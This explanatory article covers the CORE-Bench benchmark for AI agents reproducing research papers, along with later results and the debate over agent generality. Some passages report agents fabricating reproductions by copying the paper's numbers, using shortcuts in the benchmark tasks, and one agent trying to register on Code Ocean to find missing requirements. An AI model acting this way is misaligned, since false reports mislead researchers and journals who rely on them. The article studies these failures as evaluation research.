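# "Can AI automate computational reproducibility?": the 2024 AI Snake Oil post on the limits of AI agents

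## What the post says and how CORE-Bench tests reproduction

*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* is a September 2024 post by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. It announced CORE-Bench, the Computational Reproducibility Agent Benchmark, which they built with Zachary Siegel, Nitya Nadgir and Benedikt Stroebl to test whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The post responded to Sakana AI's release, a month earlier, of an "AI Scientist" meant to automate research from start to finish.

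A language model (here just "model") is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. It cannot install software or open a folder by itself. An agent can do both because it combines a model with a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to the model, repeating until the task is done or the budget runs out. That program, with its prompts, tools and checks, is called the scaffold. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which lets researchers score different agents on the same work.

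Kapoor and Narayanan make the post's bluntest claim about science as a whole, writing that visions of AI automating it "aren't within reach, and lead to flawed science". They give no date, so this reads most naturally as a judgement on the AI of 2024, with no forecast of when that might change. They contrast these visions with well-scoped chores. They argue that AI could save researchers a lot of time by checking that a paper's code yields its results, and could also help find relevant literature or write code for quick tests of an idea.

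The best agent solved 22% of the tasks at the hardest level, or 10 out of 45. This was CORE-Agent, the team's adaptation of the general-purpose agent AutoGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kapoor and Narayanan saw "massive room for improvement" but were "cautiously optimistic" that more adaptation of this kind would produce agents good enough for practical use. They also expected that agents with higher scores on the benchmark would help scientists in practice, reasoning that the hardest tasks closely resemble real attempts at reproduction.

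Their last and most hedged claim is that generality "might be a red herring", at least for economic impact. They point out that a few person-days of work had turned AutoGPT into a much better specialist. They also say that experts collectively spend millions of hours a year reproducing results, but they give no source for that figure.

### Reproducing, replicating, rewriting

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the post, defines computational reproducibility as the ability to get a study's results again using the data and code its authors provide. In practice, someone has to set up the right software, run the code, and check whether the output matches the reported results.

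Replication takes more work than reproduction because it means running the experiment again, usually with new data and sometimes with new human subjects. A psychologist can reproduce another lab's study by rerunning its statistics script on its data, but might recruit two hundred new volunteers to replicate it. Reproduction also establishes much less. It can show that the published numbers come from this code and this data, but if the code contains a mistake, rerunning it will give the same wrong numbers.

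Writing a study's code afresh from the description in the paper falls between the two and is easy to confuse with either. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) call this re-implementation. Their agents get the methods and data from social science papers but none of the original code, so they have to work out what the authors did. On CORE-Bench, agents get the original code, which already contains those steps, and the difficulty lies in getting it to run and finding the right number in its output.

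"Reproducibility" and "replicability" have no settled meaning across fields. The US National Academies define them as the post does, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), with reproducibility using the original data and code and replicability using new data. But the computing society ACM swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020, and *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) treats the new definitions as the standard authors should now follow. A computer scientist who wrote "replicability" in 2018 may therefore have meant what a colleague called "reproducibility" in 2021. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) includes a definition that contradicts the post's usage: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them."

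Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* that each project to automate reproducibility defines the task in its own way and invents a metric to match, so nobody can compare the results. In the benchmark PaperBench, agents can't use the original code and are graded with a rubric written for each paper. In REPRO-Bench, which covers social science, agents rate a paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. Snelleman and colleagues propose their own definition, under which a study is reproducible if independent investigators, working from the authors' documentation, can run similar experiments whose outcomes support the original hypotheses. The original data may not be necessary under this definition, because a claim such as "one search algorithm always beats another" could also hold up when tested on different data.

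By their standard, CORE-Bench covers only part of the job, since its questions are about a program's output, not the paper's hypotheses. This limit makes automatic grading possible, but it also means that "AI can reproduce papers", in CORE-Bench's sense, is a narrower claim than it sounds.

### Why the authors' own code fails to run

Running a finished program on its original data is often harder than it should be, mainly because scientific code depends on other people's code. A typical script loads several software libraries, and if nobody recorded which versions it used, a fresh installation fetches the current ones, in which functions may have been moved or removed. For example, the script for one CORE-Bench paper needs a component called MultiSpreading from the network-diffusion library. Version 0.6 had that component, but CORE-Agent installed version 0.14.4, which no longer did. The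 repository had no file listing the required versions, and the agent guessed that it needed an older release but ran out of budget before finding out which.

Siegel and colleagues list further causes: different processor types, different operating systems, old libraries that new hardware cannot run, and results that vary from run to run. Links can also stop working. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note from December 2025, Kapoor reports dropping one task because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works, though the code ran successfully when the team built the benchmark.

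Siegel and colleagues collected nineteen earlier studies in which researchers had tried to reproduce results using available code and data. Failure rates ranged from 3 of 17 papers in medicine to 39 of 41 in the geosciences. In finance, 484 of 1,008 results could not be reproduced, and in one economics survey, 128 of 203 papers could not. Averaging these rates would mean little because some studies counted papers, others counted single results, and they defined success differently. But they do support the claim that available code does not guarantee reproducibility.

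The post itself cites only one such figure, from the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers try to reproduce papers from leading conferences. Siegel and colleagues found that 28 of the 44 submitted reports covered papers with fully available code and data. Ten of those 28 were "only partially reproduced", and in six cases the volunteers could not fully reproduce the paper even after corresponding with its authors.

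Based on this count, the post says that over a third of the papers "could not be reproduced", which is a stronger claim than the count supports. Siegel and colleagues counted a paper as a failure if any of its main claims did not hold up or if its numbers came out significantly different. In one failure, the volunteers confirmed the paper's hypothesis but got a different top accuracy score. Not all of the 18 successes were easy, though. Many of the codebases had errors, outdated packages or thin documentation, and the volunteers had to modify the code before it would work.

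### From 5,090 capsules to 90 papers

Someone has to reproduce the papers before they can be used in a benchmark. Testing an arbitrary paper can take a few hours, and the team wanted about a hundred from several fields, so they used Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish code in "capsules". A capsule packages a paper's code and data with a description of the software environment they need, so that a visitor can rerun the code with little effort. For the benchmark, the team could then remove that description and test whether an agent could reproduce the results without it.

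They downloaded the details of all 5,090 capsules on the site. About 1,660 of these were written in Python or R and came from computer science, medicine or the social sciences, the fields and languages they wanted. The remaining criteria cut the pool much further:

- The capsule had to belong to a publicly accessible paper and include a README, the text file in which authors explain their code.
- It had to be under 10 gigabytes and finish running in under 45 minutes.
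- A fairly simple command had to be enough to start it.
- Its output had to carry proper labels, so that a question could refer to "Figure 3" or to a named table.
- Its results had to vary little between runs, and the team had to be able to reproduce them on a machine of their own.

The rule on variation excluded, for instance, a capsule that printed a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

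Ninety papers remained, 37 from computer science, 28 from the social sciences and 25 from medicine. The team used 45 for training, which meant watching agents fail and improving the scaffold in response, and kept the other 45 for testing. The 22% result comes from the test papers.

All ninety papers were known to be reproducible before any agent was tested on them. Siegel and colleagues disclose this and explain that they wanted to measure whether an agent can run the code and get its results, not whether the paper reports those results correctly. The correct answers therefore come from the team's own runs of each capsule. No task requires the agent to compare its output with the published article, although Kapoor and Narayanan describe that comparison as the final step of reproduction.

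They hope that reviewers could use such agents to spot flawed papers and that journals could use them to check submissions. Both uses would require an agent that can tell a broken paper from its own failure to install a library. CORE-Bench deliberately includes no broken papers, so an agent that declared every paper reproducible would hardly ever be wrong on it. There were a few accidental exceptions, as Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that some of 15 tasks with errors were unsolvable. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) counts the reliance on Code Ocean as a major limitation because researchers who publish there have already done much of the tidying that makes code run, so the sample leans towards projects in good order. The selection rules add to this skew by excluding long computations and badly labelled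 output.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare their benchmark with SUPER, by Ben Bogin and colleagues, which also tests whether agents can set up and run the repositories that accompany research papers. SUPER uses only Python code from AI research, and its agents work in a Jupyter notebook (an interactive document for running code). CORE-Bench covers three disciplines, uses R as well as Python, and includes questions about images. Its agents use a command line, where they can change anything on their machine.

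### One task, from question to grade

CORE-Bench turns each paper into a task with three levels of difficulty. The questions are the same at every level, but the agent gets less help at the harder ones. Much of that help is a Dockerfile, a set of instructions that the program Docker uses to rebuild a complete software environment automatically.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do |
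|---|---|---|
| Easy | The full output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| Medium | Code, data, a Dockerfile and instructions for using it | Run the Docker command, then find the answers |
| Hard | Code, data and the README | Install everything, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers |

That makes 270 tasks but only 181 distinct questions, with one to eight per paper. Some ask for a number in plain text, such as a neural network's test accuracy after its tenth round of training. Others require reading an axis label or a correlation off a plot. Every task includes at least one question whose answer nobody could plausibly guess. A task counts as solved only if the agent gets every question right, and accuracy is the share of tasks solved.

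Siegel and colleagues print the record of one Easy-level attempt in enough detail to follow. In it, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o must answer two questions about a paper on trust in the police in Colombia. It must name the sample with the lower homicide rate in 2000, using a figure on homicide rates, and report the p-value from a specified plot in another figure, which shows a predicted distribution of trust in the police.

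The agent starts by listing the results folder, which has more than thirty files with names like Figure_2.pdf and Table_A7.tex that don't describe their contents. It picks Figures 2 and 3 and sends them to a tool that answers questions about images. The tool returns an error because it does not accept PDF files, so the agent converts both figures to an ordinary image format and resubmits them. The tool then reads the homicide chart and reports that Colombia as a whole had a lower rate than the region of Antioquia. The second figure has no p-value, so the tool infers that the result is probably not significant because the plotted intervals cross zero. The agent writes both answers, "Colombia" and "> 0.05", into a file called report.json and stops.

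The p-value was in Figure A17, which the agent never opened. One wrong answer fails the whole task, even if the other answer is right. At the Hard level, the agent would first have had to get the study's code running, and it could easily have hit a problem like the one with MultiSpreading.

Each attempt runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that starts from the same state every time. When the agent finishes, a managing program collects report.json, deletes the machine and grades the report, which keeps the agent away from the answers. In the 2024 experiments, the team stopped any attempt that took longer than two hours or spent more than $4 on calls to the model.

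### Grading against three manual runs

The team grades answers about axis labels by matching text. Numbers are harder to grade because correct runs can produce slightly different results. The team therefore ran each capsule three times by hand and accepted an agent's numeric answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval computed from those three results.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next observation, given the earlier ones. The better-known confidence interval is a range for the underlying average, and it is narrower, since an average moves about less than any single run does. Siegel and colleagues print no formula of their own and refer to Spence and Stanley (2016), *Prediction Interval*, who worked out such intervals for judging whether a repeated psychology study agrees with the original. For one new observation their formula for means reduces to the standard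 one, which NIST's *Prediction Limits* also gives:

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of earlier runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. t is larger when there are fewer runs, and is about 4.30 for a 95% interval with three runs.

Suppose the three manual runs of a capsule give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.01. With a t value of 4.30, the margin is 4.30 × 0.01 × √(1 + 1/3), or roughly 0.05, so the grader accepts anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. This range is much wider than the 0.02 spread of the runs because three runs give little information about how much a result really varies, which makes t large. A confidence interval on the same numbers would be half as wide and would exclude a correct run that came out at 0.86.

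The formula also assumes that results follow a normal distribution, and NIST warns that it is less robust to departures from normality when samples are small. The sample here is very small, with three old runs and one new one. But few grades can depend on this assumption, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary.

The other 164 caused more trouble. If all three runs print 0.8215, then s is zero, the margin is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0.8215. An agent is then marked wrong if its machine rounds the last digit of a long decimal differently. Kapoor describes this problem in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Where the manual runs had been fully deterministic, the grader penalised tiny floating-point differences, which arise because computers store decimals to limited precision. Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, the version that the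 UK government hosts, has rounded each answer to the precision of the reference value since December 2025. The flaw was hard to see in 2024 because the best agent failed nearly four tasks in five, so few correct answers reached the grader.

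## What agents scored, and what the scores show

In September 2024, CORE-Agent running on GPT-4o solved 60.00% of the test tasks at the Easy level, 57.78% at Medium and 21.48% at Hard. On the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o-mini, it solved 44.44%, 32.59% and 16.30%. The GPT-4o score barely fell when the agent had to run a ready-made Docker command, but it dropped sharply when the agent had to build the software environment itself.

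Sources give the Hard result as 22%, 21% or 19%. The project website, Princeton University's *CORE*, lists 22.22%, which matches the figure in the post. For their paper, Siegel and colleagues averaged three runs and got 21.48%, equivalent to 29 successes in 135 attempts. In the abstract of the January 2025 journal version, they give 19% without explaining the change. One task is worth 2.2 percentage points, so the choice of figure matters little.

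The agent's average score depended a good deal on luck. It solved 14 of the 45 Hard tasks at least once in three runs, but only four of them in all three.

Installation was the main obstacle at the Hard level. Agents would try to install a library, fail, and try the same library again until the budget ran out. Raising the limit from $4 to $10 per task on the training papers only increased GPT-4o's score from 26% to 31% and did not improve GPT-4o-mini's at all. Successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59, because agents that succeeded did so quickly and the others kept spending without making progress.

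Agents often read the wrong figure even when they were given the output. At the Easy level, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o answered 87.88% of the written questions correctly but only 59.26% of those about images. Papers in R were harder than papers in Python, partly because R packages take longer to install and many R capsules produce a whole PDF manuscript that the agent has to search. One agent tried to get round the installation problem by looking for the missing requirements on Code Ocean's website. It tried to create an account but could not run the JavaScript the site needed. The team has since blocked agents' access to the site.

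### From 21% to "solved"

Newer models raised the score. On the team's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) reached 33.33% and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) reached 51.11%. In December 2025, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The model scored 78% with Claude Code, compared with the 42% the team had just reported with CORE-Agent.

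Carlini had also found grading errors. After the team checked the disputed answers by hand and corrected the grades, the score rose to 95%, and Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The agent still failed two tasks because of familiar problems, conflicting packages and choosing the wrong result.

Some of the errors came from the rounding problem in the grading formula, and others from vague questions or from agents reaching a correct answer by an unforeseen route. These faults stayed hidden in 2024, when agents submitted few correct answers and a failure caused by a bad answer key looked the same as one caused by a library problem. By the time an agent scored 78%, benchmark faults caused most of the remaining failures. Kapoor estimates that automatic grading was good enough for the first 80% of the benchmark and that the rest needed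 a person to grade it.

As Kapoor describes it, though, this checking focused on tasks that the grader had marked as failed, so it would have missed tasks wrongly marked as passed.

### Faulty tasks and shortcuts

In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues had a language model search the logs of strong agents for suspicious steps, then checked by hand what it flagged. They found errors in 15 of the 45 test tasks. Seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had an answer key that listed the lowest value on an axis instead of the highest.

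Other faults raised scores. In 20 tasks, a shortcut let agents answer the question without reproducing the paper, usually because a file in the repository already contained the answer. In one task, agents had to identify the label of a blue line in a plot, which they could guess because the plotting library Matplotlib assigns colours in a fixed order. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the 45 were faulty.

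The benchmark's team had manually run every paper's code three times, but this didn't catch every answer that could vary. For one task, all three runs gave the same answer, so the team treated it as fixed. Several agents then failed the task without any visible mistake, and when the team ran the code twice more, the answer changed. The question about trust in the police in Colombia had a related problem. The study's script sets its random seed (the number that makes random draws repeatable) at the beginning, so an agent that runs only the part it needs will get a different p-value.

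Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to produce a corrected 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, solved all 39 tasks, and several others missed only one. Scores should have dropped on this version if shortcuts had been responsible for the earlier high scores, so the results are good evidence that the ability Kapoor saw in December was real. They also mean that the benchmark is saturated, meaning the best agents score too high for accuracy to distinguish them.

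The team also wrote 19 tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had left out: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve configurations of Codex CLI, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, scored between 84.2% and 100% on them. This result is weaker, partly because with so few tasks even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. The team also dropped five tasks after studying the agents' wrong answers, which tends to push scores up.

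### Repeated runs and stated confidence

An agent that is accurate on average can still be hard to rely on if nobody can tell which of its answers are wrong. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents, all Codex CLI with different GPT-5 models, five more times each and prompted them to rate their confidence after each attempt. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their mean stated confidence was 32.1%.

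This underconfidence matters because none of the five agents' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than random guessing would have. Agents were less confident when more of their commands had failed, but the number of failed commands did not correlate with whether the final result was correct. About seven in a hundred such reports would be wrong, and a journal editor could not use the confidence ratings to find them. The more accurate agents also gave more consistent results from run to run, though five agents are too few to establish a pattern.

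### Twenty papers, with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized study to find out whether agents save researchers time. Five evaluators, all with a master's degree in data science, tried to reproduce one chosen result from each of 20 papers. Ten were award-winning machine learning papers, and ten were social science papers already assessed by the Institute for Replication, a network that rechecks published studies.

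Each evaluator worked on ten papers, five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 and five with ordinary web searches and no generative AI. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and one without. There were 50 sessions, each limited to three hours.

Some people work faster than others and some papers are harder than others, so the team estimated the effect of the agent with a regression that allows for both:

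log(duration) = α + β · manual + paper effect + evaluator effect + error

Here "manual" is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for a session with it. The estimate of β was 0.7485. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means manual work took e^0.7485, or 2.11, times as long as assisted work. The standard error was 0.0919, which with only five evaluators implies a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The real saving may be larger, since five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did.

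In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started the machine and given it the task. In the other six, people stepped in with anything from a small hint to a complete change of direction. In all 25 sessions, the evaluators thought the agent had helped set up the software, which was where agents had got stuck in 2024.

For 18 of the 20 papers, at least one attempt matched the published number. But the team had only the papers to compare with, not verified answers, so the study measures speed and cannot establish correctness.

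The study has other limits too. All five evaluators were co-authors and knew when they had the agent's help, so their expectations could have affected how they worked. The team published the session logs, so others can partly check for this. Award-winning papers may have better documentation than most, and the team only chose results it expected to take less than 45 minutes of computing. Someone who reproduces a paper by hand also learns how its code and data work, and the study does not count that as a benefit.

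### Less tidy papers

Researchers who had no part in CORE-Bench have since tested agents on messier material. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, by Meysam Alizadeh and colleagues, introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 questions about 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The code came from several repositories, where packages often lack a list of dependencies or contain file paths that exist only on the author's computer. The team removed names and titles from the material and blocked web searches. But they kept only papers whose code produced at least two of the published figures or tables, so the benchmark still tests agents on papers whose code mostly works.

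Opus 4.6 in Claude Code answered 93.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI answered 62.1%. Under CORE-Bench's stricter rule, where one wrong answer fails the whole paper, the scores were 78.0% and 35.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 97.4% in Codex CLI on CORE-Bench v1.1. The two teams used different prompts and rules, but the gap is wide enough that a near-perfect score on CORE-Bench doesn't show that an agent will do as well on other papers. GPT-5.3-Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the questions, often because it could not install an R package or fix a file path.

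Alizadeh and colleagues also ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. With titles and authors visible, each agent got every paper right. Without them, Claude Code fell to 81.0% of papers and Codex to 69.0%. They conclude that the agents had partly retrieved or inferred answers from the identifying details. That is plausible, but Codex also went from no outright failures to failing on 16.7% of the questions. Either it had previously answered some questions without running the code, or removing the details made some of the code harder to run.

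Agents do even worse when nobody has checked beforehand that a paper can be reproduced. *ClaroAI-Bench*, a 2026 test built on biomedical papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, requires an agent to find a paper's data and code and then run the code. Claude Code reproduced 20 of the 33 computational papers (60.6%). Papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as restricted ones, so restricted access probably explains part of the shortfall.

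### Can an agent recognise a paper that does not reproduce?

Alizadeh and colleagues included ten questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench that no one could answer because data or code was missing, so the correct response was to report that. They tested the agents with only the code and data, then with the published paper added as a PDF. In a third version, the agents had the PDF and were prompted to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the published ones.

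| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, the paper and the steering prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed, they tended to copy the expected number from the paper and report it as if they had reproduced it. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to the steering prompt. This seems right for Codex, which scored 90.0% with the paper but no steering prompt. But Claude Code's whole drop came with the paper, and the steering prompt made no clear difference, since 63.3% and 70.0% are only two attempts apart out of 30 (ten questions, each run three times). The paper's effect matters more in practice, because anyone who checks a submission will have the paper and may well give it to the agent.

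The same changes improved the agents' overall scores. With the paper and the steering prompt, Codex's score on all questions rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, and it almost never gave up. Persistence helps when a question has an answer, so on a test with few impossible questions it will look like an improvement with no downside.

Missing data is also a relatively easy problem. A paper's code can run without crashing and still produce wrong results because it merges two datasets incorrectly or uses different control variables from those the paper describes. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether teams could find such mistakes. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which worked without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in the lead and minimal human oversight. Each team had seven hours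 to reproduce results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some of the papers contained errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public.

Human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), reported that AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams.

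The paper came out in 2026, but its experiment ran from February to November 2024, so it tested ChatGPT from the same period as CORE-Agent's 21% score. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to what agents can reproduce now, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a likely lower bound. The result on errors is harder to dismiss because the high scores of 2026 don't address it. Neither CORE-Bench nor SocSci-Repro-Bench tests whether an agent can find a mistake in code that runs.

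REPRO-Bench, where agents grade a paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4, comes closer. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) uses 112 papers whose reproducibility people have already assessed in published reports. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), the papers were deliberately chosen to include both strong and weak cases. The best agent in 2025 graded 36.6% of them correctly, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In March 2026, *PaperRepro* (2026) reported a relative improvement of 21.9% over the best earlier system, which would mean a score of about 45% if that system scored 36.6%. The same researchers found and corrected faults in REPRO-Bench, so some of the grades counted as wrong may have been right.

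When Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved, he announced a plan to test agents on real-world papers at a large scale. He hoped this could eventually show how reproducible papers are in different fields and whether reproducibility is improving. Such an estimate would have to distinguish papers that can't be reproduced from those an agent merely failed to reproduce, and the agents' stated confidence would be little help.

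## Does it matter whether an agent is general?

In 2024, CORE-Agent, which the Princeton team had adapted to CORE-Bench, scored well above the general agent it was based on. Kapoor and Narayanan took this as a reason to rethink how much generality matters. Most of the near-perfect scores in 2025 and 2026, however, came from models run with the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex CLI, which are general coding tools.

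A system is usually considered more general the more kinds of task it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines the highest level of its scale as a "fully general AI system", which can do every cognitive task that humans can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something close to that. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the AI as Normal Technology post that definitions of AGI typically require a single system to do everything "out of the box", with no changes between tasks.

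The post defines generality as the inverse of task-specificity, so a system is more general the less human effort it takes to fit it to a given task. By this definition, AutoGPT could be bad at reproducing papers and still be fairly general if someone could quickly adapt it to do this well. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) similarly describes narrow AI as the kind that typically needs some human reprogramming after even a small change of task. The post's definition makes this a matter of degree, measured by how much reprogramming is needed.

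Goldfeder and co-authors (2026) also reject human intelligence as the model of generality. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, they would judge a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks. But they mean a system that learns by itself, while Kapoor and Narayanan count the hours a programmer spends adapting it.

### What a few days of work changed

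AutoGPT with GPT-4o solved 6.67% of the Hard tasks (3 out of 45), while CORE-Agent solved 21.48%. Siegel and colleagues spent a few person-days on the adaptation, mostly reading logs of failed attempts. They list the main failures and what they did about each.

| What went wrong with AutoGPT | What the team added |
|---|---|
| It wrote no report.json, or labelled its answers wrongly | An automatic check that the file exists and has the right labels |
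| It often failed to read results in PDF or HTML files | Instructions on which tools to use to extract text or convert pages to images |
| It took answers from the wrong file | An instruction to list the whole results folder and look at the five most relevant files before using the image tool |
| Its command tool did not support environment variables (named values such as a folder's location) | An instruction to write out full file paths |
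| It installed libraries in reaction to errors, without a plan | An instruction to work out and install all dependencies before running the code |

Apart from the automatic check, these were all sentences added to the prompt. Another sentence told the agent never to use AutoGPT's own command for running Python files, because that command could not find the libraries the agent had just installed.

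The team also built a specialised agent from scratch, but this took far longer and the agent performed worse. This comparison supports their view of generality better than the jump in scores does, because it shows that AutoGPT was a useful starting point even though it could hardly do the task.

The size of the jump is less certain. The team ran AutoGPT only once and made all the changes together, so the scores don't show which change helped most. Even before those changes, the team had given AutoGPT a tool for reading images and fixed how it handled commands and long outputs. The team did not count these earlier modifications as adaptation because they would help with many other tasks.

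### From cheap adaptation to a "red herring"

The post's argument has three steps:

1. The economic value of automating a task depends on the total cost of getting a system that does it.
2. Adapting a general agent to computational reproducibility was cheap.
3. If the same is true of other tasks, it matters little for economic impact whether a system works unmodified.

This is appealing because adapting an agent can take far less time than the agent saves. Suppose the adaptation takes 40 hours and the finished agent saves an expert two hours per paper. The agent would make up for the adaptation time after 20 papers, and over 10,000 papers it would save 20,000 hours. An agent that needed no adaptation would save only 40 hours more, a difference of 0.2%. Kapoor and Narayanan say that even a person-year of programming would be worthwhile. If that is 1,800 hours, the agent would make up for it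 after 900 papers.

But the example assumes an agent that can do the job, and a few days of work had only tripled a low score. The post's claim that adaptation took little work therefore rested partly on the expectation that more such work would be enough.

The example also leaves out human work that recurs with every paper. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying the task, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the work into pieces. If an expert needs 90 minutes to check each result, the agent saves half an hour per paper instead of two hours, and it takes 80 papers to recover the time spent adapting it. This makes automation less valuable, but it doesn't make generality more important, because someone would have to check an unmodified system's results too.

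Reproducing papers may also be unusually easy to adapt an agent to, because all the work happens on a computer and failures leave logs that a programmer can read. There is some evidence that specialised setups help with other tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that most did 10% to 30% worse, in relative terms, in a general setup than in setups made for each domain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only 7% worse. These figures measure how much specialising helps, but not how much work it takes. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody systematically tracks that effort, so the third step remains a conjecture.

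Small tasks are a more serious problem for the argument. Someone who does a 15-minute chore 20 times a year spends five hours on it, so 40 hours spent adapting a system to it would take eight years to recover. Much work may consist of such chores, and a system is only worth using for them if it works almost immediately. *Agentic Systems Should Be General* argues that agents should be built to do well in new environments, and that developers too often work on narrow benchmarks in isolation. Kapoor and Narayanan could best reply that adaptation takes less work as systems become more general in their sense. Once it takes only a paragraph of instructions, users can write it themselves. But by then the system is close to working without adaptation, and the two ideas of generality hardly differ in practice.

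In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor writes that developers who build their own scaffolds have to keep modifying them as new models come out. They could keep using an old scaffold with an old model for as long as the provider offers the model, but they would miss out on improvements.

Finally, adapting an agent to a benchmark can raise its score without making it more useful. Nadgir and colleagues warn that developers may fit an agent to a benchmark's quirks, such as its output format. The check on report.json is an example, since a researcher reading the answer would not care how the agent had labelled it. Keeping the training and test papers separate guarded against fitting the agent to particular papers, and CORE-Agent with GPT-4o solved only about two fewer test papers than training papers. But both sets came from Code Ocean and used the same answer format,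 so this comparison can't show whether an agent is fitted to CORE-Bench as a whole.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) adds that an open task tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a heavily scaffolded one tests whether it can carry out and adapt a given method. A journal that wants its submissions checked may need only the second ability.

### Did stronger models need less adaptation?

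Siegel and colleagues predicted in 2024 that agents with stronger models would need even fewer task-specific changes. Their evidence was that the changes had helped the weaker model more. That was true at the Easy level, where GPT-4o-mini gained 36 percentage points and GPT-4o gained 24, but at the Hard level both gained about 14 or 15.

Later results let us compare CORE-Agent, by then rebuilt on the smolagents library, with the model makers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The figures for the original benchmark come from Kapoor's note, and those for the corrected version, v1.1, come from Nadgir and colleagues.

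| Benchmark | Model | CORE-Agent | Maker's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Original | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| v1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |
| v1.1 | GPT-5.4, medium effort | 51.3% | 94.9% |

The prediction was right in that recent models do very well in general coding scaffolds. Siegel and colleagues did not predict that a specialised scaffold could hold a strong model back, as CORE-Agent seems to have done with GPT-5.4. The model solved 20 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI.

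The other gaps on v1.1 are small. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent on the original benchmark, but less than 8 points higher on the corrected one, a difference of three tasks. Both the tasks and the grading changed between the two versions, so the scaffold may explain less of the December 2025 result than it first seemed to. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, also by three tasks.

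Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in software, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. That fits the prediction, though the second range covers just three scaffolds and mixes two models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test of five models with three scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this. The scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, by up to 28 points on the harder questions.

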